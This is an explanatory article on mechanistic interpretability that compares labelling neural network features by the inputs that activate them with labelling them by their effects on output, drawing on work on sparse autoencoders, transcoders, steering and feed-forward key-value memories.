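# Input-side and output-side explanations of neural network features

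## What a feature is and the two ends at which it can be described

A feature is a unit of a neural network's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for something, such as a city, a language, a closing bracket, or a tone of voice. It may be a single neuron or a direction in the space of the network's activations. Certain inputs activate a feature, and its activation changes what the network computes next. An input-side explanation describes those inputs, and an output-side explanation describes how the model's output changes when someone amplifies or removes the feature. The two explanations often disagree.

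The study of features belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts. A large language model can yield millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have other language models write the labels. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, point out that these automated pipelines have concentrated on the inputs that activate a feature and disregarded its influence on the output. Anyone who uses such a label to predict or change the model's behaviour is therefore relying on a description written without examining how the feature affects that behaviour.

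The word "feature" is used loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits among the things called features, which share little except that each is an internal unit one can intervene on. Some authors also use the word for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain this second confusion using philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that carries it) and its content (what it represents). In those terms, a neuron or a direction is a vehicle, and a dispute over its label is about content. Williams and colleagues leave open whether content depends on a vehicle's relation to inputs, to outputs, to training examples or to other vehicles.

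*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature for a concept as a structure whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of" that concept. This definition covers both the input side and the output side, and it assumes that one concept will fit both. Researchers have to check whether that holds for a given unit.

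### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind current chat assistants, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result:

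x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it by a linear projection and writes to it by addition. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a feature in layer 5 can act directly on layer 6, layer 30 or the output.

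After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at each position by its output matrix, also known as the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each product is a logit, the raw score for that token as the next one, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities. A vector that points along the row for "France" raises the logit of "France". (Models also rescale the stream at several points. Elhage and colleagues leave this out of their equations, since up to a scaling factor one can fold it into the neighbouring weights.)

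### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A standard MLP computes W_out σ(W_in x + b), plus a constant, where σ is a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each neuron has a read vector r (a row of W_in), a bias b, and a write vector w (a column of W_out). Its activation is σ(r·x + b), and it adds this activation times w to the residual stream.

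The architecture doesn't require r and w to resemble each other. Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that these neurons may delete information from the stream. If so, such a neuron fires when a concept is present and then removes it. A label based only on what triggers the neuron would name the right concept but leave out that the neuron removes it.

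Single neurons are awkward things to label in any case, because many are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis, superposition, holds that models store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding such directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, went on to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. An SAE is a small separate network that takes an activation vector x and rebuilds it. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*:

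a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The list a has one entry for each feature and many more entries than x. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the activations, and this keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Feature i has two vectors. Its encoder direction is row i of W_enc, which, with the bias, determines when the feature fires and how strongly. Its decoder direction is column i of W_dec, which the feature contributes to x̂ when it fires.

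A small calculation shows why training might give a feature different encoder and decoder vectors. Suppose two features have overlapping decoder directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the first feature also used (1, 0) as its encoder direction, an input containing only the second feature would give it a score of 0.6. The encoder direction (1, −0.75) detects the first feature better, because it gives a score of 1 on that feature and exactly 0 on the second. The cosine similarity between this encoder direction and the decoder direction is 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The two vectors differ more in trained SAEs. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 and concludes that one should not force the two to be equal. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call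 the encoder detective and the decoder generative, and for that reason take the decoder vectors as the learned features.

The 0.5 is limited evidence of how much a feature's trigger and effect differ. An SAE reconstructs a vector x that the model has already computed, so its decoder direction describes a component of x, and the feature's effect depends on what later layers do with that component. The encoder and decoder directions can differ merely because of interference between features, even when the same label fits both the trigger and the effect. They can also be nearly parallel when later layers turn the component into something else.

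A transcoder brings the two ends further apart by design. It has the same equations as an SAE, but its training target is the output of the MLP, where an SAE's is its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and λ sets how heavily the second term penalises activity. Each transcoder feature therefore reads from what enters the MLP and writes to what leaves it, much as a neuron does. The direct influence of one such feature on another in a later layer, at the same token, is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. The activation changes with the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends, which makes it a statement about the model in general.

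The weights alone can also give a first view of either end. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder direction by the model's embedding matrix, the table of starting vectors for tokens, to see which tokens would directly activate the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are surname endings, mostly Polish. At the output end, vocabulary projection multiplies the decoder direction by the output matrix to list the tokens whose scores the feature directly raises or lowers.

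### Steering, clamping and ablation

To learn what a feature does, researchers change it while the model runs. Steering means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. Clamping is a form of steering that holds the feature's activation at a chosen value whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen, following Templeton and colleagues, clamp an SAE feature in a way that preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Their procedure simplifies to

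x_new = x + (α − a_i) d_i

where α is the chosen value, a_i the activation the feature would have had, and d_i its decoder direction. Everything else in x stays as it was. Ablation goes the other way: one sets the activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and sees what depended on it. The average is often the fairer choice, since zero may be a value that the rest of the model seldom meets.

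Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a public demonstration of steering, in which Anthropic served, for a limited time, a version of Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. When Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, the first on the list was "Golden Gate". In this case, a single label seems to describe both the inputs that activate the feature and its effect on the output.

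### A neuron with two candidate names

It need not. The neuron below is invented, in a model with a residual stream of three numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Suppose that the first number is 2 when the current token is "Paris" and 0 otherwise. On "Paris" the stream holds

x = (2, 0, 1)

The neuron has read vector (1, 0, 0) and bias −1. The dot product is 2, the bias brings it to 1, and the ReLU leaves it there, so the activation is 1. The write vector is (0, 3, 0), and the stream becomes (2, 3, 1). The rows of the output matrix are (1, 0, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1, 0) for "France" and (0, 0, 1) for "the". If no other layer intervenes, the scores for the next token are these:

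| Next token | Logit without the neuron | Logit with the neuron | Probability without | Probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 67% | 24% |
| France | 0 | 3 | 9% | 67% |
| the | 1 | 1 | 24% | 9% |

The neuron fires on "Paris" and raises only the logit of "France". The other two probabilities fall because probabilities must sum to one, but their logits don't change, which is a reason to measure a feature's direct effect in logits. Ablating the neuron returns the logit of "France" to 0.

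When the current token is not "Paris" and the stream holds (0, 0, 1), the neuron is inactive. If we clamp its activation to 1, the stream becomes (0, 3, 1) and "France" gets the highest logit, even without the token that normally activates the neuron. Its output can also affect later neurons. One with read vector (0, 1, 0) would receive the same 3 and could pass it on, transform it or cancel it.

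The best name for this neuron depends on what the reader wants to predict. "Paris" describes the passages that activate it, but would mislead someone who turns it up expecting the model to write about Paris. "France" predicts the result of turning it up but is wrong about when the neuron fires, since the token "France" does not activate it. "After Paris, promote France" is correct on both counts, but it is longer and takes two investigations to establish.

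The same choice arises for every feature in a real model, where the streams have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and no one decides in advance what each number means. Researchers have defended naming a feature after its trigger, its effect, or the link between them. The link seems the natural choice for a real feature described by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war. Together, the trigger and effect suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would have suggested alone.

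Part of the disagreement is about what it is for an internal state to mean something, and experiments may never settle it. Much of the rest can be tested. One open question is whether labels written from the text that activates a feature predict what happens when someone amplifies it. A more basic question is whether any amount of such text could determine the effect. Features may be tuned to the input in early layers and to the output in late ones, in which case no single labelling policy would suit a whole network. The effect may also vary with the amount of amplification and the surrounding text, in which case even "France" would be too simple a label. The information an explanation needs to include also depends on its use. Someone tracing how a model reached an answer needs to know both why a feature activated and what effect it had, while someone choosing a feature to steer with can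 largely ignore what normally activates it.

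## The case for describing features by what activates them

Most published feature labels are input-side explanations. They rest on the view that a feature stands for whatever reliably makes it fire. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines explaining a feature as describing the input patterns that cause it to activate. Bricken and colleagues hold a milder version of this view. They first require that people can interpret when a feature is active, and then check that interpretation by requiring the feature's downstream effects to be consistent with it.

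### How researchers write and test a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron in the older, smaller model GPT-2 had fired, and asked it for a short explanation. Given only that explanation and a passage, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In a post of the same name, OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

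Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features later that year, but sampled text from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by the passages that activate them most. Claude predicted the activations of SAE features much better than those of neurons.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a cheap open-source method for labelling features from the text that activates them. They run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature activates. For each feature, a second language model reads 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a label. They then test the label as a classifier. In "detection", a model must use the label to tell which passages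 activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it must tell which passages have the right tokens marked. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Labels written from only the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be precise but too narrow, while labels written from the full range of activation strengths can be too broad to be informative.

Current versions test their explanations by experiment. SAGE starts with the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and has a language model propose four explanations. For each one, the model writes new text that ought to activate the feature, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation accordingly. Han and colleagues compared the results with labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They measured how well text written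 from a label activates the feature. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, the score was 0.12 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.67 for SAGE's explanations. Gains in predicting activations on existing text were smaller, and one layer of Qwen3-4b showed none. Han and colleagues call the first measure a test of "causal validity", but it tests only whether text activates the feature and provides no evidence about how the feature affects the output.

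The method is still improving. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored labels on whether matching prompts activated the feature and whether near-miss prompts left it inactive. On 100 features, SAGE scored 78.3% and their own agent scored 91.4%.

### Reasons for starting with the input

An SAE feature is defined partly by what activates it. Given the layers before it, the feature's encoder direction and bias determine its activation on any text. Its decoder direction is also part of the definition but doesn't determine its effect on the output, which also depends on the later layers. A description of what activates the feature therefore approximates something already fixed, which is harder to say of a description of its effect.

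Bricken and colleagues found some support for identifying features by what activates them when they compared two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. A feature for Arabic script in one model had a close match in the other, with activations that correlated at 0.91, but the two features' vocabulary projections correlated at only 0.23. In a more extreme case, two features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for a scientific journal, had activations that correlated at 0.98 and projections that correlated negatively. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next in such citations, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens had little in common. When the team counted only effects on the tokens that actually came next, similarity of effect was closely related to similarity of activation. The comparison is therefore evidence against matching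 features by their full lists of promoted tokens, but much weaker evidence against matching them by effects that matter in practice.

Activating examples also come from the model's ordinary operation. Amplifying a feature to ten times its maximum puts the network in a state that no text in the dataset produced, and the result may reflect the size of the increase as much as the feature's role. Paulo and colleagues point out that a strong enough intervention is trivially easy to interpret, since it can force the same output whatever the prompt. Recording activations avoids this problem, though the problem is less serious for ablation than for amplification, since an SAE feature is at zero on most tokens anyway. Recording activations also takes less computation, because one pass over a corpus covers every feature, while an ablation study needs a separate run for each feature at each position.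 But OpenAI concedes that labels based on natural text describe a correlation, so even one with a high score may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Some uses of a feature depend only on what activates it. Someone who wants an alarm when a model handles insecure code has to know what sets the feature off, and can ignore what it would do if amplified. The alarm should have few false alarms and few misses. Activating examples are good evidence about false alarms. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens in Bricken and colleagues' study, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. Misses are harder to find from activating examples because they occur where the feature is inactive. The Arabic feature, for example, does not fire on the common Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature fires. Templeton and colleagues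 had more trouble measuring misses than false alarms, partly because it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept.

People using a monitor built on triggers also have to be cautious about what they infer from an alarm. Templeton and colleagues found that their feature for unsafe code activates on pictures of people bypassing security measures, and they warn that knowing about lies is different from lying. Trigger labels seem sufficient for detecting that a subject has come up, but someone trying to detect what a model is about to do would also want to know the features' effects.

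Other features have effects that are hard to put into words. Templeton and colleagues found some that fire at a particular position in a list, whether the item there is a name, a Greek letter, or a meaningless pair of capitals. "Third item in a list" clearly describes what activates such a feature. Which tokens the feature should promote is less clear, since the next item could be almost anything, and a list of promoted tokens might look like noise. These features may still have an effect, perhaps through later features that track the count or determine when the list should end, but Templeton and colleagues describe only where they fire.

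### Cases in which the label predicted the effect

Defenders of input-side labels can also point to steering experiments. Templeton and colleagues labeled features in Claude 3 Sonnet using only the contexts that activated them, and they steered on prompts where the features were normally inactive. The procedure therefore did not guarantee that the effect would match the label.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping this feature to ten times its maximum observed activation made the model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

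The team examined a feature for errors in code. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid arguments. The team noted that these results showed only what the feature responds to, so they used steering to find out what it does. When they set the feature to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. Setting it to a large negative value made the model respond to a faulty program with the output the program would have had without the bug.

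Another feature activates on functions that perform addition, including those that add only by calling another function. The team clamped it to five times its maximum activation and asked the model for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. This case is perhaps the most persuasive, because one could predict a specific wrong answer from the label, but only a change of topic from the bridge label.

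Some labels were less useful for predicting a feature's effect on the output. A feature for awareness of gender bias fires on text about the sex ratio in various professions. Clamping it made the model complete a sentence about a nurse with female pronouns and then comment on the stereotype. The comment fits the label, but a reader could equally have expected the model to avoid the stereotyped pronoun.

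The way the team chose these cases limits what we can conclude from them. The bridge and transport features are two of four that the team picked for their "straightforward interpretations", and the team warned that these four do not represent the SAE's features in general. The team found the code error feature by looking for features active in programming contexts, and looked for most safety-related features using prompts about the concept of interest. The clamping strength also varied from case to case. The experiments show that a label written from activating text can predict a feature's effect, sometimes in detail, but they give no estimate of how often it does.

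Bricken and colleagues ran a broader test on a much smaller model. They gave Claude the activation-based label of a feature or neuron and asked whether it would promote a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing. The labels therefore carried some information about effects, but the model had only one layer, so features acted on the output with no further layers in between. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) casts doubt on whether even high-scoring labels predict the results of interventions on neurons in GPT-2 XL, a deeper model.

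### Labels that change with the corpus

A label written from a corpus may describe the corpus as much as the feature. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found this in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset on its own would have led to a different, confident label.

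The team then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were the top ten for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in only 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Directions chosen at random in the activation space looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

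Bolukbasi and colleagues give a largely geometric explanation. The four datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one small cluster in each dataset, and they resemble each other even if the direction has no single meaning. (Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy have a lot in common, as do those in Brazil, but mostly for reasons unrelated to being far north.) Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. Still, some directions did carry the same information in all four datasets. In 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs.

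Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, and a mixed corpus partly does this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes this argument for its study of neurons that promote a particular next token, which uses text from many sources. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. SAE features are also arguably better candidates for a single meaning than BERT's neurons or random directions, because they are trained to activate sparsely. This reduces the problem, but SAE features can still be polysemantic, and some never fire on a given corpus.

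Writing new test text is a stronger remedy. Neuronpedia labeled one feature in Qwen3-4b as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". For a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on thread locks in code, SAGE also tested a sentence about a man locking a door, and the feature stayed inactive. These tests use text from outside the corpus, but the initial guesses still come from the ten corpus passages that activate the feature most strongly, so SAGE could fail to test a trigger that none of them suggests.

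Liu and colleagues' agent can work without the corpus even at the start. It inserts each token of the model's vocabulary into a short template and records which ones activate the feature. After refinement, labels from this method scored 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for labels that began with corpus examples. Corpus dependence therefore looks like a flaw that better testing can mostly fix, at least for features with short triggers. Testing one token at a time is unlikely to activate a feature that responds to a whole paragraph.

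### A correct trigger with the role left out

The other main objection is that a label can describe a feature's trigger correctly and still miss what the feature is for, as "Paris" does for the invented neuron. Better testing of triggers doesn't solve this problem, which OpenAI lists among the limitations of its method. The label "fires on full stops" would be correct whether the neuron signals that the next word should start with a capital letter or adds one to a count of sentences. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely".

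One reply is that an input-side label is only meant to describe what activates a feature, not the feature's role in the model, and that those who want to know about its effects can investigate them separately. This is fair as long as people use the label that way, but they can easily read a bare noun like "cats" as the meaning of the feature.

A more ambitious reply is that what a feature does usually follows from what activates it, because a language model's task is to predict what comes next. Bricken and colleagues observe that all the features they found in their one-layer model make sense both as responses to an input and as actions on the output. One of them fires mostly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of nouns such as "denominator". Anyone who knows English could guess that effect from what activates the feature. The guess is harder in a deeper model, where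 a feature in the middle layers may act mainly on other features.

Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet shows that how strongly a feature activates can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. They asked the model to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ablated each active feature to measure its effect on the answer, Sacramento. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The team admits to some cherry-picking in this example. Input-side labels made the important features easy to understand once the team had found them, but finding them required ablation.

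## The case for describing features by what they do to the output

Ablation identified the features that mattered for the answer "Sacramento", and their trigger labels became useful only afterwards. People who prefer output-side explanations take this as a reason to describe features by their effects. Later layers receive only a neuron's write vector multiplied by its activation, so two neurons that write the same vector with the same strength have the same effect on those layers, whatever text activated them.

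### Keys that match and values that promote

The output-side view owes much to research on the MLP, which many papers call the feed-forward layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat each of these layers as a memory with thousands of entries. Leaving out biases, they write the layer as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each kᵢ is a key and each vᵢ a value, which are other names for a neuron's read and write vectors. The key matches a pattern in the text so far, f(x·kᵢ) measures how strongly it matches, and the layer adds up the values, weighted by these strengths. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each value represents the tokens likely to follow its key's pattern. In their illustration, a key matches phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and its value makes "while" more likely.

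"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. On the input side, annotators found at least one pattern in the top passages for every one of 160 sampled keys. On the output side, the researchers multiplied each value by the output matrix, took the highest-scoring token, and compared it with the token that came next in the key's top passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. This is a strict test, since it asks for one exact token out of about 270,000, but 3.5% is still weak support for a claim about values in general. The results were better for the 100 values with the most confident predictions. For 46 of them, the predicted token followed at least one of the key's top 50 passages. One value's predicted token, "part", came next in 92%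 of its key's top passages, including one that ended "owing in large".

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, made a looser claim and found more support for it. They argued that a value promotes a concept, which need not be the next word. If e_w is the output matrix's row for token w, and mᵢ is the neuron's activation, then adding mᵢvᵢ to the stream gives

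p(w) ∝ exp(e_w·x) · exp(mᵢ e_w·vᵢ)

The second factor is the neuron's contribution. Geva and colleagues call the product e_w·vᵢ the static score because it depends only on the weights. The activation mᵢ changes with the input but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. As long as mᵢ is positive, the neuron therefore ranks the vocabulary in the same order on every prompt, and that order can be read from the weights. The equation leaves out the effects of later layers.

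The team asked graduate students to look for concepts among the 30 highest-ranked tokens of each value. One value in GPT-2 ranked "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top. In the Wikipedia model, the students linked 55.1% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. The figures for GPT-2 were 37% and 16%. Most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no concept, though the team thinks the students missed some concepts because they saw word fragments without context. When Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar comparison using activating sentences in BERT, random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The contrast is only a hint that token lists are harder to over-interpret, because the two studies used different models and scoring rules.

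An intervention gave stronger evidence. The team spent less than five minutes searching the token lists for values that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and picked ten without looking at what activates them. They then set those ten to an activation of 3 while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, compared with 46.9% when a filter blocked a list of banned words. The model's predictions of ordinary text became somewhat worse, but general disruption probably doesn't explain the drop, because ten values chosen by an automatic toxicity grader reduced the share only to 52.7%.

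A single value seldom determines the layer's output. In the 2020 study, a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's combined output was not the top token for any individual neuron's value. An output-side label for one neuron therefore describes only one of hundreds of contributions to the layer's output.

The key-value reading is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to newer models and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

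### Simple effects with complicated triggers

Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one whose effect on what the model writes is simple to describe. Their example is a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Activating it makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but they found no simple description of the inputs that activate it. The feature's detection score was 0.6. Guessing gives about 0.5, and the median for features from SAEs of this kind is 0.74.

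Features with simple triggers, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, would also meet the definition. The reputation feature is useful to the output-side case because its effect is much easier to describe than its trigger.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger of a feature that promotes words about reputation can be described loosely, as contexts where the next words are likely to concern reputation. But this describes the trigger by its effect, and to apply the description a reader must predict what the model is about to write. In general, explaining a feature by its inputs means approximating everything the model computed before that feature. Paulo and colleagues expect this to become harder as models become more capable, while some effects stay simple. Suppose that a feature in a model good at arithmetic promotes the token "7". One word describes its effect, but its trigger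 might include every problem whose answer is seven, and anyone checking a label for that trigger would have to solve the problems.

The case for describing features by what they do to the output seems sound for features at the end of a long computation. It is less persuasive for features at the start, which may respond to a single word and influence the output through many later features. The list-position features in Claude 3 Sonnet also have simple triggers but effects that are hard to name.

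Paulo and colleagues' second argument is that someone who wants to steer a model needs to know what a feature causes, and a correlation between the feature and some kind of text doesn't establish that. They add that causal findings tend to generalize better to other kinds of text. That is plausible, but researchers measure an effect on a particular set of prompts, and it could differ on others.

Their own method measures effects on passages that naturally activate the feature. They collect 40 such passages and cut each one off at the first token that activates the feature. For ten of them, they amplify the feature at the last token and show a language model which next tokens gained the most probability. The language model then writes a short label such as "numbers". On the other 30 passages, the model under study writes up to eight more tokens, once with the feature amplified and once without.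 The label's score is

S = E[log p(z | steered text)] − E[log p(z | ordinary text)]

where z is the label and p is the probability that a separate scoring model gives to the label after reading the text. A positive score means that the label fits the steered text better. They compare features at a fixed strength, measured by how far the push shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

Trained SAE features scored higher than the features of an untrained SAE, whose effects remained uninterpretable even in late layers. Trained features also scored higher in later layers, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to proximity to the output. Features with poor activation-based labels scored slightly higher too, as one would expect if some of them are output features.

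### Vocabulary projection and token change

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned the output-side view into two ways of labelling features automatically. The first is vocabulary projection, which extends the key-value reading from neurons to SAE features. Given a feature's vector v_f, which for an SAE feature is its decoder direction, they compute

w = W_U LayerNorm(v_f)

where W_U is the output matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step. The result has one score for each token in the vocabulary. They send the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to an explainer model, GPT-4o mini, which writes the label. LayerNorm brings long and short vectors to about the same length, so the scores rank tokens but give no indication of how strong the feature's effect is.

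Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared ways of labeling an SAE feature, using either its encoder or decoder direction and either the model's embedding or output matrix. They chose the decoder direction with the output matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27% of the resulting labels passed their test, compared with 14% when they used the encoder direction, but the samples were small and the confidence intervals overlapped. The test was an odd way to choose a method for describing effects, because it measured how well the labels described the text that activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues may therefore have rejected a variant that describes effects better.

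The second method, token change, requires running the model:

1. Take 32 random passages of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and record the logit of every vocabulary token at each position.
2. Clamp the feature to a high activation and run the same passages again.
3. Average each token's change in logit over all positions and passages.
4. Send the 20 tokens at the top of the resulting list and the 20 at the bottom to the explainer model.

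Gur-Arieh and colleagues call vocabulary projection correlative and token change causal. Projection measures how closely a feature's vector lines up with each token's row of the output matrix, and predicting an effect from it relies on that similarity. The prediction should be fairly safe near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the feature's effect. Token change compares two runs that differ only in the clamp, so any difference in the logits is caused by the clamp, including its effects through later layers.

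The invented neuron that promotes "France" can show how the two methods come apart. Its write vector is (0, 3, 0). Add a second neuron in a later layer, with read vector (0, 1, 0), bias −1 and write vector (0, −1, 1). On a token other than "Paris" the stream holds (0, 0, 1), and clamping the first neuron to 1 changes it to (0, 3, 1). The second neuron now has an activation of 3 − 1 = 2 and adds (0, −2, 2), which leaves (0, 1, 3). Ignoring LayerNorm, the two methods give these results for the first neuron:

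| Token | Score from vocabulary projection | Change in logit from token change |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 |
| France | 3 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 2 |

Projection gives the label "France", while token change ranks "the" first. Token change correctly describes the clamp's effect on this input, but on random passages, clamping usually activates the feature where it would otherwise be inactive. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by using passages that already activate the feature, though they must first scan a corpus to find them.

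Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that a major advantage of vocabulary projection and token change is how little compute they need. They estimate that producing activation-based labels for every MLP neuron in Gemma-2 2B, a smaller relative of the 9B model, takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations with a corpus of 25,000 passages of 128 tokens. They estimate 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations for vocabulary projection, about 140 times fewer, and 9.9 × 10¹³ for token change, about 390 times fewer. These differences would be larger with a larger corpus.

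The estimate for token change looks too low for labelling every neuron in the model. One scan of the corpus processes about 3.2 million tokens and covers all the neurons at once. Token change needs a separate clamped run of 1,024 tokens for each neuron, so it reaches the scan's token count after about 3,000 neurons, and the model has more than 200,000. Starting each run at the neuron's own layer would save some compute, but far too little to make up the difference. Token change takes little compute to label a few features. For labelling all of them, only vocabulary projection offers a clear saving over a scan of this size.

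### Features with no known trigger

Output-side methods can also describe features for which no one has any activating text. Researchers call an SAE feature dead if it never activates on the corpus they use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that dead features make up as much as 29% of some SAEs for Gemma-2 2B. Activation-based methods have no examples from which to describe these features, but a dead feature still has a decoder direction, so one can project that direction or clamp the feature.

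The team sampled 1,850 features that were dead according to Neuronpedia, spread evenly over layers and between residual-stream and MLP SAEs. For each feature, they used output-side descriptions to build about 1,600 prompts. A language model wrote 150 of them as sentences that seemed likely to activate the feature, and the rest were random combinations of the tokens that the two methods listed. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

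They revived 62% of the residual-stream features (491) and 9.1% of the MLP features (85), though if the sample was split evenly between the two types, 491 would be 53%. Either way, many of these features were not dead in any strong sense. In one of the clearest examples, the tokens promoted by a feature in layer 23 suggested the label "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". A prompt about player agency and branching narratives activated the feature. When the team amplified it, the model wrote about game tutorials and looking for friends to play with.

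The contribution of the output-side descriptions is less clear. In 73% of the revivals, the successful prompt was a single listed token after the start-of-text marker, and only 12% came from written sentences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen tokens, so some of these features might have responded to many short prompts. Liu and colleagues' agent, which inserts every vocabulary token into a template, would be a natural control because it uses no information about a feature's effect on the output.

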